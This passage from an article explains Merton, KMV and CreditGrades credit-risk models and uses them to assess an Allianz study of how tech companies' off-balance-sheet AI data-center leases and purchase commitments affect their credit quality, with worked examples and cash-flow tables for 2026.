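[ln(100/12.5) + (0.04 − 0.045) × 5] / (0.3 × √5) = 2.054 / 0.671 = 3.06.

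The company would default only if its assets did about three standard deviations worse than expected, and the chance of that is 0.11 percent over the five years. The shares are worth $89.8 billion and the debt $10.2 billion. The possibility of default lowers the value of the debt by only $1.8 million.

### Finding values that nobody can observe

The difficulty is that V and σ are not published anywhere. A balance sheet gives what the assets cost, less depreciation, rather than what the business would sell for. But share prices are public, and so is their volatility. The model links that volatility to the assets through a companion equation,

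σ_E = N(d₁) × (V/E) × σ

where σ_E is the volatility of the shares. With two equations and two unknowns, an analyst can solve for V and σ by trial and error.

In the example, the analyst would see shares worth $89.8 billion with a volatility of 33.4 percent. A sensible first guess for the value of the assets is the value of the shares plus the present value of the debt, or $89.8 billion + $10.2 billion = $100 billion. The first guess for asset volatility is 33.4 × 89.8/100, or 30 percent. The analyst puts both guesses into the equations and adjusts them until the equations reproduce the observed share value and volatility. For a company with this little debt, the first guesses are almost exact.

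KMV, a San Francisco firm that Moody's bought in 2002, sold a more elaborate version. Its head of research, Bohn (2006), explained in *Structural Modeling in Practice* that this version used three years of weekly data for North American companies. In the usual form of this method, the analyst starts with a trial volatility, finds the asset value that matches each week's share price, and measures how volatile those asset values were. The analyst then uses the result as the next trial volatility and repeats the process until the number stops changing.

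### Why much more debt barely moves the spread

Gemmill and Marra (2019), in *Explaining CDS Prices With Merton's Model Before and After the Lehman Default*, write the model's credit spread as

s = −(1/T) × ln[N(d₂) + N(−d₁)/L]

where L is the present value of the debt divided by the value of the assets. The table applies this to the same $100 billion of assets with different amounts of debt and volatility.

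| Debt | Asset volatility | Distance to default | Chance of default in five years | Spread, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 30 percent | 4.4 | 0.0005 percent | 0.001 |
| $12.5 billion | 30 percent | 3.1 | 0.11 percent | 0.35 |
| $25 billion | 30 percent | 2.0 | 2.1 percent | 8.6 |
| $5 billion | 40 percent | 3.1 | 0.09 percent | 0.35 |
| $12.5 billion | 40 percent | 2.1 | 1.8 percent | 8.9 |

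An increase in debt from $5 billion to $12.5 billion is 150 percent, the increase Allianz reports when it includes off-balance-sheet commitments. The chance of default becomes about 230 times as large, but the extra spread on $10 million of bonds is about $350 a year.

With $5 billion of debt, the company defaults if its assets lose 95 percent of their value. With $12.5 billion, the assets must still lose 87.5 percent. Both outcomes are very unlikely at a volatility of 30 percent. Lenders also lose little when the company does default, because its assets usually end up only slightly below its debt. With $12.5 billion of debt, lenders lose about 16 percent on average in the model. Even if they recovered only 40 cents on the dollar, the spread would be little more than 1 basis point.

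Volatility affects the spread much more than debt does. Raising volatility from 30 to 40 percent widens the spread as much as raising debt from $5 billion to $12.5 billion. With debt at $12.5 billion, the same increase in volatility adds 8.5 basis points. At 30 percent volatility, debt would have to double to $25 billion to add about as much.

A model rating can therefore fall a long way while the modeled spread hardly changes, because different ratings can reflect tiny default probabilities that produce almost the same spread in dollar terms. For the same reason, multiples are a poor guide to the size of a change. In the table's first two rows, the spread grows 300-fold and is still about a third of a basis point, so the six-fold rise in modeled spreads that Allianz reports is hard to interpret without the starting level.

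The table keeps the assets at $100 billion, so the shares lose value as debt increases. An analyst who adds leases to a model usually keeps the observed share price instead. If the shares stay at $95.9 billion, their value in the first row, adding $7.5 billion of debt implies assets of about $106 billion. The implied asset volatility also falls, to 28 percent, because the same share volatility now applies to a smaller part of the total. The distance to default is then 3.4 instead of 3.1, and the spread is 0.1 basis points. In effect, the analyst has assumed that the leases are worth what they cost, which may be true but is the assumption a worried bondholder wants to test.

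### What a KMV-type model changes

Companies often keep operating when their assets are worth less than everything they owe, because much of the debt isn't due yet. Vasicek (1984), in *Credit Valuation*, an early KMV paper, built this into the model by assuming that a company defaults only if its assets are worth less than the debt due by the date in question. He wrote that long-term debt is "as good as capital" for a short-term lender.

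KMV later replaced total debt with the default point, which is short-term debt plus half of long-term debt. Companies tend to default when their assets fall to about this level, according to *KMV / Crosbie-Bohn adjustments*, a page of documentation for a credit-modeling software package. If $2.5 billion of the example's $12.5 billion in debt is short-term, the default point is 2.5 + 0.5 × 10 = $7.5 billion, and the distance to default rises from 3.1 to 3.8.

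Under this rule, if an analyst treats both leases and purchase orders as debt, a dollar of Microsoft's orders due within a year raises the default point twice as much as a dollar of rent due in 2040. A total made up mostly of long leases would therefore have a smaller effect in a KMV-type model than in Merton's.

KMV also stopped using the normal distribution to turn a company's distance to default into a probability. Kealhofer and Bohn wrote that experience with actual defaults showed the shape of the distribution "must be measured, rather than assumed". The firm grouped companies by distance to default and counted how many in each group later defaulted. By 2006 its database covered more than 7,600 defaults over some 30 years.

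Suppose 5,000 companies have had a distance to default of 4, and 20 of them defaulted within a year. The model would give any company at that distance a 0.4 percent chance of default. The normal distribution gives 0.003 percent, at which probably none of the 5,000 would have defaulted. A map based on real defaults therefore shows more risk at safe companies, though its accuracy depends on how similar they are to the companies in the database. The database is of little use for a company with assets of several trillion dollars.

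The formulas also differ in how fast they assume assets grow. Merton's version uses the risk-free rate, which is correct for pricing a bond but usually too slow as a forecast. KMV used the growth it expected, less payouts such as dividends and interest. If the example company's assets grow by 8 percent a year and it pays nothing out, its distance to default is 3.4 and its chance of default under the normal distribution is 0.04 percent instead of 0.11 percent. The gap between the two probabilities reflects the reward investors want for bearing risk.

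### What CreditGrades changes

The risk-software firm RiskMetrics developed CreditGrades with Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. Finger, Finkelstein and colleagues designed it to match the prices of credit default swaps (*CreditGrades Technical Document*, 2002), whereas KMV was designed to predict actual defaults.

In this model, a company defaults as soon as the value of its assets falls to a barrier, which can happen at any time before the debt is due. The barrier's exact level is uncertain because, Finger and colleagues reasoned, outsiders can't know a company's true leverage until it fails. That concern is reasonable for companies with large commitments outside their reported debt. They used records of about 300 US companies that defaulted between 1987 and 1997 to put the barrier at 50 percent of debt on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percent around that. For a company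 with $12.5 billion of debt, the average barrier is $6.25 billion, and there is about a two-in-three chance that the barrier lies between $4.4 billion and $8.1 billion.

The chance that the company survives for t years is

P(t) = N(−A/2 + ln(d)/A) − d × N(−A/2 − ln(d)/A)

where

d = (V/B) × e^(λ²) and A² = σ²t + λ².

B is the average barrier and λ is its standard deviation, 0.3. The other symbols mean the same as before. CreditGrades sets V equal to the value of the shares plus B instead of finding it by trial and error.

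The uncertain barrier raises the model's spreads on short-term debt, which would otherwise be too low. When assets move smoothly and the barrier is known, a healthy company has almost no chance of defaulting next month, so the model gives its short-term debt a spread near zero. If the barrier may be higher than expected, the company could already be close to it, and the spread rises to reflect that risk.

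But this hardly matters for a company as safe as the one in the example. With the standard settings and a 50 percent recovery for bondholders, CreditGrades gives a five-year spread of about 0.002 basis points with $5 billion of debt, 0.4 with $12.5 billion, and 9 with $12.5 billion and 40 percent volatility, all very close to Merton's figures. The barrier is lower than in Merton's model, but the company can hit it at any time, and lenders lose more when it does. The three models' results are not independent, because all of them use the same share prices and the same debt.

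A table of sample spreads in the CreditGrades document shows the same pattern. If a company's shares are worth six times its debt and have a volatility of 30 percent, its spread rounds to zero basis points. Doubling the debt raises the spread to 4 basis points, while raising volatility to 50 percent instead raises it to 42.

The standard CreditGrades method excludes off-balance-sheet commitments. It gives full weight to bonds and loans, gives half weight to most other liabilities, including many leases, and leaves out unpaid supplier bills. But Finger and colleagues tried adding disclosed off-balance-sheet obligations for several telecom and technology companies in 2001. This adjustment raised WorldCom's debt from 46 to 90 percent of the market value of its shares, mostly because of operating leases.

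WorldCom's modeled spread rose roughly in line with the added debt. The company already had so much debt that a fairly small fall in the value of its assets could cause a default, so additional debt mattered right away. The authors left open whether this was a trading opportunity, since investors could already read about the leases in WorldCom's accounts. The yearly price of insuring its debt rose from about 170 basis points in September 2001 to about 850 by April 2002. That fits the view that investors had underestimated the risk, but WorldCom's share price had also fallen by more than half, so the leases can't fully explain why the forecast proved right.

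### Spreads that are too low for safe borrowers

Merton's model has a long record of giving safe companies spreads that are too small. In *Structural Models of Corporate Bond Pricing*, Eom, Helwege and Huang (2004) tested it and four later models on 182 bond prices from 1986 to 1997, choosing companies with simple debts. Merton's model gave spreads that were too low, while most of the newer models gave spreads that were too high on average and inaccurate for individual bonds.

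Gemmill and Marra studied 40 investment-grade US companies from 2005 to 2012. Before Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, these companies had average leverage of 13 percent and an average swap price of 40 basis points. Merton's model, applied in the usual way, gives prices close to zero for companies like these. Gemmill and Marra could match market prices only by assuming a fat tail, meaning that investors price in a much larger chance of a catastrophic fall than a normal distribution of returns implies.

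Researchers still disagree about why the market charges borrowers so much more than the model predicts. Carr (2006), in *Harvard's Financial Scientist*, a profile of Merton, attributed much of the gap to illiquidity, the difficulty of selling corporate bonds quickly. Culp, Nozawa and Veronesi (2014), in *Option-Based Credit Spreads*, checked this by imagining companies whose only asset was the S&P 500 share index, bought partly with borrowed money. Such a company's debt is worth the same as a government bond minus a put option on the index (the right to sell the index at a fixed price), and both the bond and the option have market prices.

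The researchers therefore needed no assumption about how asset values move. Imaginary two-year bonds about as likely to default as real ones rated Aaa or Aa had an average spread of 51 basis points, compared with 62 for the real bonds. Index options are easy to trade, so illiquidity can't explain most of that spread. Culp and colleagues think investors demand a large premium for insuring against rare disasters. This is better evidence than a model that assumes one cause or the other, although a share index is more diversified than any company.

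In Allianz's study, therefore, a modeled spread below the market spread does not show that bondholders are well paid, because the modeled spread would usually be lower even if the bonds were fairly priced. A change in the modeled spread is more informative than its level, but it may also be too small, since the same thin tail makes extra debt appear to add almost no risk.

The models are better at ranking companies by risk. In tests on 107 companies in 2001, CreditGrades put a random pair in the same order of risk as the swap market 76 percent of the time in January and 83 percent in November. Bohn reported accuracy ratios of 0.65 for Merton's basic model and 0.80 for KMV's, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking of defaulters and 1 is a perfect one. Bohn worked for the company selling KMV's model, but the difference is large.

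Outside researchers were more critical. Bharath and Shumway (2008) concluded in *Forecasting Default with the Merton Distance to Default Model* that the form of Merton's equation is useful for forecasting defaults but that his default probability leaves out important information. Once they allowed for credit ratings and the features of each bond, that probability was only weakly related to the default probabilities implied by swap prices. *Specification Analysis of Structural Credit Risk Models* found that five structural models reproduced swap prices poorly, especially for investment-grade companies. The models were better at explaining how much swap prices move when share prices do.

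### Dependence on share prices

Vasicek saw reliance on share prices as a strength. He argued that investors have already studied a company's prospects, and that a single lender is unlikely to value the company better than all of them together. He did not think it essential to check whether a company would have enough cash for its payments, since a company with valuable assets can sell some of them, borrow or issue shares.

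This sometimes works well. Xerox's shares fell from almost $30 in March 2000 to less than $5 at the end of the year, and Merton told Carr that his model had signaled trouble before Moody's cut the company's debt to junk in December.

CreditGrades did less well with Enron. During most of 2000, it put Enron's average five-year default chance at 1.47 percent, which made the company look safer than the typical A-rated company, at 3.75 percent. Enron's shares reached $90 that August. Both of the model's main inputs were wrong, because Enron's accounts left out more than half of its debt and investors who trusted those accounts paid too much for the shares. The estimated default chance rose to almost 9 percent by mid-August 2001, well before the bankruptcy in December, but the shares had lost half their value by then.

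The choice of volatility can matter just as much. CreditGrades normally calculates it from the past 1,000 trading days, about four years. When investors began to doubt the conglomerate Tyco's accounts in early 2002, its bond spread rose above 500 basis points, while the model's spread reached only about 230. Option prices implied that Tyco's shares had become far more volatile, but the four-year average had hardly moved. With a volatility closer to what option prices implied, the model gave a spread of 580 basis points.

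In a crisis, share prices tend to fall as volatility rises, and together they widen the credit spread by more than the sum of their separate effects. The example company, with $12.5 billion of debt, starts with a spread of 0.35 basis points. The spread rises to about 6 basis points if its shares lose half their value, to 9 if its asset volatility rises to 40 percent, and to about 45 if both happen.

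CFO, a magazine for finance executives, described the same weakness in a Moody's KMV study from the years after the dot-com crash. The median company's long-term obligations had grown by almost half, while its assets had grown by less than 1 percent. The magazine warned that if share prices lost momentum, many indebted companies could soon be back where they were just after the crash.

### Many payments treated as one debt

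Merton's formula covers only one debt, due on one day, but the tech companies' commitments are thousands of payments over as long as 30 years. Suppose the extra $7.5 billion in the example is rent of $500 million a year for 15 years. Only $2.5 billion of it falls due within the five years, so under Vasicek's original rule the company would have to cover a total of $7.5 billion in that time, not $12.5 billion. Counting all the rent as due in year five makes default look more likely than it is. Leaving out the later rent makes it look less likely than it is, because a company that must keep paying rent after year five will find it harder to borrow in year four.

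The formula also requires a fixed amount, which some commitments don't have. Meta's Louisiana guarantee could cost between nothing and about $28 billion, and a large payout is most likely in an AI slump, when Meta's other assets would also be losing value. Counting the whole guarantee as debt overstates the risk in good times, but leaving it out understates the risk in the slump that bondholders are worried about.

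## What the models found when the commitments were added

### Recognized debt alone

Allianz first ran its models on the debt already on the companies' balance sheets. By that measure, the eight look very safe. Their debt is 0.2 to 6.8 percent of their assets, which Allianz considers broadly consistent with ratings from Aaa to A. The models' results matched the official ratings and market prices for most of the companies.

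The model results for Meta, Oracle and SpaceX were weaker than their official ratings. Allianz attributes Meta's result to high leverage and the other two to volatile share prices.

Before Allianz added any commitments, the models rated Meta Baa, at least four notches below S&P's rating of AA-, which corresponds to Aa3 on Moody's scale. That is surprisingly harsh, because at leverage of 6.8 percent, Meta's assets could lose 93 percent of their value and still cover the debt. At a volatility of 30 percent, Merton's formula gives a default chance of about 0.004 percent over five years, which is far too low for a Baa rating. Allianz must use a stricter scale to convert its results into letter grades, but its summaries don't explain that scale. Changes in the model ratings are therefore more informative than the ratings themselves.

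Oracle's official ratings were Baa2 and BBB earlier in the year, according to the Swiss bank Syz Group, so the models must have placed it at Baa3 or below. S&P also cut Oracle by one notch, to BBB-, in July because of "an uncertain path to profitability", Jones (2026) reported in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*.

Allianz's explanation for Oracle is puzzling, though. Oracle had about $122 billion of long-term debt, which would be 6.8 percent or less of its assets only if they were worth at least $1.8 trillion. Meta's assets, by comparison, would have to be worth only $1.2 trillion, even though Meta is the larger company and Allianz singles it out for high leverage. Allianz may have counted only half of long-term debt, as KMV-type models do. Either way, debt probably contributes more to Oracle's weak result than Allianz suggests.

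SpaceX's result is the least reliable of the three. The company listed its shares 11 days before selling its first bonds in June 2026, according to the Japanese bank MUFG (2026), so only a few weeks of share prices were available by the middle of the year. KMV used three years of prices and CreditGrades about four. A volatility estimate based on a dozen daily returns has a standard error of about a fifth of the estimate, so the true figure behind an estimate of 60 percent could easily be 50 or 70 percent. Allianz may have used option prices or data on similar companies to make up for the short price history.

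### Notches or categories

Adding the off-balance-sheet commitments raises the debt burden by nearly 150 percent on average, and roughly quadruples it at Microsoft and Meta. If that increase is a simple average across the eight companies, the debt burden of the other six still doubles on average.

Allianz writes that adding the commitments lowers model-implied credit quality by one to two notches, but it uses "notches" to mean whole rating categories. Its examples are Microsoft, which moves from Aaa to A, and Meta, which moves from Baa to Ba. The table counts both moves in standard notches, such as the step from A1 to A2.

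| Company | Smallest possible move | Largest possible move |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Aaa to A | 4 notches (Aaa to A1) | 6 notches (Aaa to A3) |
| Meta, Baa to Ba | 1 notch (Baa3 to Ba1) | 5 notches (Baa1 to Ba3) |

The published versions agree only if a "notch" means a whole letter category. Press releases from ACREDIA and from Allianz Trade in Hamburg both describe a fall of up to two rating steps, but Microsoft alone falls by at least four true notches. The average fall could still be one to two true notches if the other companies hardly moved, but the maximum could not be two. If a "notch" is a whole letter category, the average company would lose roughly three to six true notches.

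The Dutch version also differs on how many companies are affected. Johan Geeroms of Allianz Trade told Analist.nl that credit quality worsens by one to two steps at "several" companies, so it may not change at others. No change seems likely for a company with few leases.

Meta's drop is smaller than Microsoft's but matters more because it takes Meta from investment grade to junk. If rating agencies made the same cut, many bond funds and insurers whose rules exclude junk bonds would have to sell, or at least stop buying. The bonds that paid for Meta's campuses in Louisiana and Texas would probably be downgraded too, since S&P ties their rating to Meta's. Those bonds and Meta's own long-term debt total about $124 billion. Other companies in the sector could also find it harder to borrow, since AI-related borrowers account for roughly 30 percent of the net new supply of investment-grade dollar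 bonds, according to IESE.

Meta's suppliers would also feel it. Under its loan terms, CoreWeave could borrow $1.5 billion less against a $10 billion contract with Meta.

A model rating has none of these consequences, because it does not affect what funds may hold. S&P would have to cut Meta's rating by seven notches to put it in the same category, and in October it saw no need to change any of its ratings for the big tech companies.

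### A sixfold rise from a very low level

The average modeled credit spread rose sixfold once Allianz included the commitments. In its stress tests, Allianz also reports that recognizing the leases adds about 10 basis points. If both figures describe the same change, the average spread rose from about 2 basis points to about 12.

Allianz compares the sixfold rise with swap prices, which only a little more than doubled over the past year, and concludes that swap prices reflect the direction of the risk but not its size. In basis points, however, the average swap price rose by 28, almost three times the models' increase of 10. The two increases may also differ in kind, since the rise in swap prices happened over a year, while the models' increase seems to come mainly from adding a category of debt to the calculation.

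The models usually underestimate, so 10 basis points may well be too low. But a sixfold rise from about 2 basis points is only weak evidence that the market still has a large adjustment to make.

The low starting level of the modeled spreads explains two of Allianz's other findings. Ratings fall before spreads react, or "long before" in Allianz Trade's version, and AI profits would tighten spreads very little even if they arrive. A modeled spread of 12 basis points can tighten by at most 12, however successful the company is.

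### The ranking against other US companies

Allianz also ranked the eight companies' model-implied credit quality against a broad set of US corporate borrowers. The strongest is at the 97th percentile and the weakest at the 2nd. The average is near the 62nd, which Allianz calls barely better than a median credit.

Probably none of the companies is close to that average. Allianz calls the group "bifurcated", and an average of 62 could come from five companies at the 90th percentile and three at the 15th. The average is therefore of little use to someone who holds only Microsoft and Apple bonds.

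One of the eight companies ranks in the 2nd percentile, so about 98 percent of US borrowers look safer, presumably including many that agencies rate as junk. Allianz does not name the company in its summaries, but Oracle and SpaceX are the most likely candidates because their shares are volatile. If it is Oracle, the models' result is far worse than its S&P rating, which is still investment grade.

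Other borrowers also have off-balance-sheet commitments. Airlines order aircraft years ahead, for example, and retailers sign leases on shops that are not yet built. If Allianz added such commitments for the eight tech companies but not for the thousands of companies it compared them with, the tech companies' ranks are too low.

Allianz argues that rising share prices and falling volatility gave the companies their high ranks, and that new debt is now eroding that benefit. The companies are adding the debt on a schedule, but their share prices can fall within a quarter.

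### The stress test

Allianz modeled such a reversal as a "severe" repricing in which shares fall 10 percent, volatility rises 10 percentage points and debt rises 50 percent. Distance to default falls by two standard deviations, and modeled spreads widen by about 20 basis points. Recognizing leases equal to 150 percent of debt widens spreads by only about 10 basis points, though the effect differs greatly between companies.

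The table shows which part of the shock matters most for the steady company from the previous section, which has $100 billion of assets, $5 billion of debt due in five years and an asset volatility of 30 percent. It applies Merton's formula and treats the 10 points as a rise in share volatility.

| Change | Distance to default |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 |
| Shares down 10 percent | 4.3 |
| Debt up 50 percent | 3.9 |
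| Share volatility up 10 points | 3.2 |
| All three | 2.7 |
| Debt up 150 percent, nothing else | 3.4 |

The combined shock causes a loss of 1.7 standard deviations, a little less than Allianz's figure of two. Volatility accounts for most of that loss, and the fall in share prices for very little. A 10-point rise in volatility causes a larger loss than adding all the leases.

However, the full shock adds only 1.4 basis points to this company's spread, so Allianz's average of 20 must come mostly from weaker companies. Suppose a second company has $6.8 billion of debt, $100 billion of assets and an asset volatility of 50 percent.

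| Modeled five-year spread, basis points | Steady company | Volatile company |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.001 | 13 |
| After adding leases worth 150 percent of debt | 0.1 | 49 |
| After the severe repricing | 1.4 | 91 |

In a hypothetical group of six steady companies and two volatile ones, the leases would add 9 basis points on average and the repricing about 21. Both averages are very close to Allianz's results, even though six of the eight companies hardly change. The real group may look different, but the example shows why the large differences Allianz mentions matter more to a bondholder than the average does.

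A 10 percent fall in share prices is also mild for a test called severe. Allianz Trade estimates elsewhere that the stock market could lose up to 30 percent if an AI bubble bursts. Using a 30 percent fall instead raises the steady company's spread from 1.4 to only 2.6 basis points, but such a crash would probably raise volatility by much more than 10 points. If volatility rose by 30 points, the spread would reach about 70 basis points, so even the steady company is safe only if its share price doesn't become much more volatile.

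### The comparison with mid-2022

Allianz calls mid-2022 the natural stress test. The companies had far less debt then, yet they still looked vulnerable in the models. Allianz found that volatility and the time horizon mattered more than that year's sharp fall in tech shares or rising interest rates.

The formula gives the same result. If the steady company had half as much debt, $2.5 billion, but an asset volatility of 40 percent, its distance to default would be 3.9 instead of 4.4. The time horizon has an even larger effect. With its usual debt and volatility, the company is 10 standard deviations from default if the debt is due in one year, 4.4 if it is due in five, and 3.1 if it is due in ten. A ten-year lender therefore has much more reason to care about new commitments than a one-year lender.

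SpaceX was not listed in 2022 and had no public share price to put into the models, so Allianz must have left it out of the comparison or used a substitute. The results for the other seven companies still support the main point that today's low volatility hides part of the effect of rising debt. If volatility returned to its 2022 level, the same models would give worse results than they did then, because the companies now owe much more.

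### The assets that the commitments pay for

The most obvious objection to Allianz's method is that it counts a company's payments for a data center as debt but leaves out the data center and the income it will earn. A company that promises $10 billion for a building worth $10 billion is no poorer than before.

Adding Meta's future leases to its debt more than triples its leverage, whether or not the leased buildings are also counted as assets. If Meta's $83.7 billion of long-term debt is 6.8 percent of its assets, those assets are worth about $1.23 trillion. Adding $279 billion of future leases to the debt alone raises leverage to 29 percent. Adding the buildings to the assets at the same value lowers that to 24 percent.

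The objection may not apply to Allianz's models. In such models, a company's assets equal the value of its shares plus its debt. *Structural Models*, an online textbook chapter, starts from this identity. An analyst who adds leases to the debt and keeps the observed share price therefore also adds the building to the assets, at about its cost. The share price already reflects the income investors expect from the building. Allianz used share data and company filings, so it probably did this, at least in its Merton model. CreditGrades would add only about half of the building's cost, since its default barrier averages half of the debt.

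Keeping the share price fixed creates a different problem. In *What Would The Merton Model Say About AI Capital Spending?* (2026), Lotfi Karoui of the bond manager PIMCO points out that AI spending may make a company's assets more valuable but also increases what it owes. Bondholders get no share of the gains, so they need to know how risky the new assets are as well as what they are worth.

The volatile company starts with a spread of 13 basis points and then adds leases worth 150 percent of its debt.

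| Assumption about the new assets | Spread, basis points |
|---|---|
| They are worth nothing | 85 |
| They are worth what they cost and are as volatile as the company's other assets | 74 |
| They are worth what they cost, and the shares keep the same price and volatility | 49 |
| They are worth what they cost, have a volatility of 80 percent and move in step with the other assets | 94 |

If the new assets are like the rest of the business, leaving them out overstates the spread by 11 basis points. The usual method, in the third row, gives a much lower spread than either of the first two. It also lowers the estimated volatility of the assets from 50 to 47 percent. That drop is only possible if the new assets carry almost no risk, and a specialized building that depends on demand for AI is far riskier than that. If the new assets are much riskier than the existing business, as in the last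 row, including them gives a higher spread than leaving them out.

If Allianz kept share prices and volatility fixed, it probably understated the effect on the weaker companies. If it kept the assets fixed instead, it probably overstated the effect, though by less than the objection implies. For a company as safe as the steady one, either choice changes the spread by less than a basis point.

However, counting rent due years from now at full value overstates the debt. Discounting the volatile company's leases by 24 percent, the same discount as on Microsoft's finance leases, lowers the company's spread from 49 to 40 basis points. The spread would be lower still if some commitments never turned into payments, as Moody's expects.

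A fairer test would discount each payment according to when it is due and count guarantees only in the scenarios where a company would have to pay them. It would list the new data centers as separate assets with their own volatility, and treat the other US companies in the ranking the same way. It would then include a scenario in which the buildings turn out to be worth half of what they cost.

The difficult part is choosing how closely the value of the new assets moves with the value of the old ones. Meta's advertising business might do well even if an AI slump made its data centers nearly worthless, and its bondholders would then face little risk. Oracle has less protection, because much of its expected growth comes from renting out the data centers that would lose their value.

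## Whether the companies can pay from their income

In its models, Allianz judges a company largely by its share price. A lender can also check directly whether the company brings in enough cash to pay its bills. Operating cash flow is the cash a company's everyday business brings in after it pays staff, suppliers and taxes. Capital spending is what it pays for things that last, such as buildings and computers. Operating cash flow minus capital spending is free cash flow, the money left for repaying debt, paying dividends or saving. If free cash flow is negative, the company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares.

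### Cash flow in the third quarter of 2026

Through 2024, the largest tech companies covered most of their capital spending with operating cash flow, according to Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. By the third quarter of 2026, three of the four biggest spenders had negative free cash flow, as 王 (2026) reports in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

| July to September 2026 | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Capital spending plan for the year |
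|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $45 billion | About $79 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | At most about $64 billion | $45.2 billion, including some leases | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |

The first two Amazon figures are rough estimates. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending at just over $210 billion, up 84 percent in a year. The three companies other than Amazon account for about $131 billion of that.

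Amazon's position is the weakest of the four by this measure. Its free cash flow was −$42.4 billion over the 12 months to September, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's was still $19.7 billion over the same period, although it was negative in the last two quarters (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

Part of Alphabet's shortfall may be temporary. Changes in items such as unpaid customer bills, taxes and inventory used $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter. The inventory probably includes AI chips that Alphabet now sells to other companies. Without these changes, its free cash flow would have been about $8 billion.

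The planned increase in spending is a bigger problem. Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). Its operating cash flow over the past 12 months was about $180 billion. If that grows by 13 percent, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, it will reach about $203 billion, and Alphabet will need another $97 billion.

Alphabet could afford to borrow that much. At 5 percent interest, it would pay just under $5 billion a year, or 3 percent of its latest quarterly operating income, annualized. But its long-term debt is already almost six times what it was a year ago. In the third quarter, it sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back no shares.

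S&P expects these four companies, Oracle and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow as a group in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. If S&P is right, the group's income will not fully cover the build-out for at least two years, and lenders and shareholders will have to supply the rest.

Free cash flow can also make a company that leases data centers look better than one that builds them. When a company builds a data center, the whole cost counts as capital spending, which reduces free cash flow. When it rents one under a finance lease, it records most of each payment as repayment of a loan, which doesn't reduce operating cash flow or, as usually calculated, free cash flow. Some companies do subtract these repayments, so free cash flow figures are not fully comparable between companies.

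### Payments due within a year

Few filings show when the commitments fall due, though Alphabet's and Microsoft's do in part. The Alphabet figures come from 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速！未履行采购承诺飙升至8110亿美元 算力扩张进入新阶段* (2026).

| June 30, 2026 | Total | Due by June 2027 | Due later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, purchase and other commitments | $811 billion | $201 billion | $610 billion |
| Microsoft, purchase commitments | $194 billion | $169 billion | $25 billion |
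| Microsoft, all leases | $444 billion | About $31 billion | About $412 billion |

Alphabet has to pay 25 percent of its commitments within a year, compared with 87 percent of Microsoft's purchases, so Microsoft's orders are a poor guide to when other companies' commitments fall due. The slower schedule reduces what Alphabet has to pay in 2027 but commits its money for longer.

At both companies, the amount due within a year is close to a year's planned capital spending, probably because many of these orders are capital spending already under contract. Adding Alphabet's commitments to its capital budget would count some of the money twice, although 金融界 describes the two as separate.

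The commitments make it harder to cut spending. If Alphabet had stopped signing contracts in June, it would still have owed $201 billion over the next 12 months, more than its operating cash flow over the previous 12 months. This comparison slightly overstates the burden, because operating cash flow already subtracts payments for some of the same things, such as electricity and video rights.

Alphabet kept taking on commitments, and by the end of September it had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. These total about $1.05 trillion, with payments due beyond 2031. Alphabet had also promised up to $98.5 billion in support for other companies' data centers and power equipment.

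### The argument that these are ordinary operating costs

A supermarket chain with 15-year leases on its shops may owe billions in rent, but it pays each month's rent out of that month's sales, so its lenders don't expect it to have the full amount in the bank. By the same reasoning, a data-center lease or a power contract is a future operating cost, and a lender should compare each year's payments with that year's income.

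On that basis, the strongest companies look safe. Alphabet's $1.05 trillion in commitments equals about two years of its current revenue, and the company has more than five years to pay. Microsoft's $558 billion in commitments in mid-2026 equaled about a year and a half of its revenue. Their main businesses are still growing. Meta's operating profit fell 37 percent in the third quarter, but it would have risen 11 percent without $9.9 billion of legal costs.

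Customers have already signed contracts for much of the new capacity. Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted business revenue still to come at the end of September, according to its *FY27 Q1*, though this includes office software as well as computing. Alphabet had $567.7 billion. Oracle had $664 billion at the end of its latest quarter, according to Software Strategies Blog. The three total $1.91 trillion, compared with about $1.89 trillion for the same companies' commitments at the latest dates available.

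Michael Lebowitz, a portfolio manager at RIA Advisors, gave different reasons for calm in an August 2026 article on Advisor Perspectives. He argued that investors already knew about the commitments, because they are in the filings, and that the real credit problem was Oracle's. When he added the commitments to debt, the total was about equal to shareholders' equity at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, about twice equity at Meta, and more than ten times equity at Oracle.

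Those ratios used filings from the spring, when Alphabet's commitments were about $408 billion. The commitments were 2.6 times as large by September, so Alphabet's ratio is out of date unless its equity grew just as fast. Lebowitz's other argument, which does not depend on the date of the filings, is that bondholders need a company to have enough cash from all its businesses, so they can be repaid from advertising or software even if the AI investment turns out badly.

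Allianz's fund management company, Allianz Global Investors, is also fairly calm about the largest hyperscalers. In *AI*, a note for bond investors, it describes them as "fundamentally strong credits" and sees no significant worsening in their credit quality. Earlier in the year, Allianz's *AI capex cycle* argued that the hyperscalers' market positions and large cash reserves made them less sensitive to economic shocks. Subran and Hirt, two of the four people who wrote the September paper, contributed to it.

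Lebowitz and Allianz Global Investors manage other people's money, and the latter recommends data-center debt to its clients. That gives them a reason to be optimistic, although it doesn't make their figures wrong. A finance academic who is worried about AI debt in general also writes, in a Chicago Booth article, that the hyperscalers are not in financial difficulty.

### Fixed payments and uncertain revenue

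The supermarket comparison has a weakness. A supermarket knows roughly how much food its customers will buy next year, but the tech companies have committed to fixed rents when nobody knows how much AI computing customers will want in 2031, or at what price.

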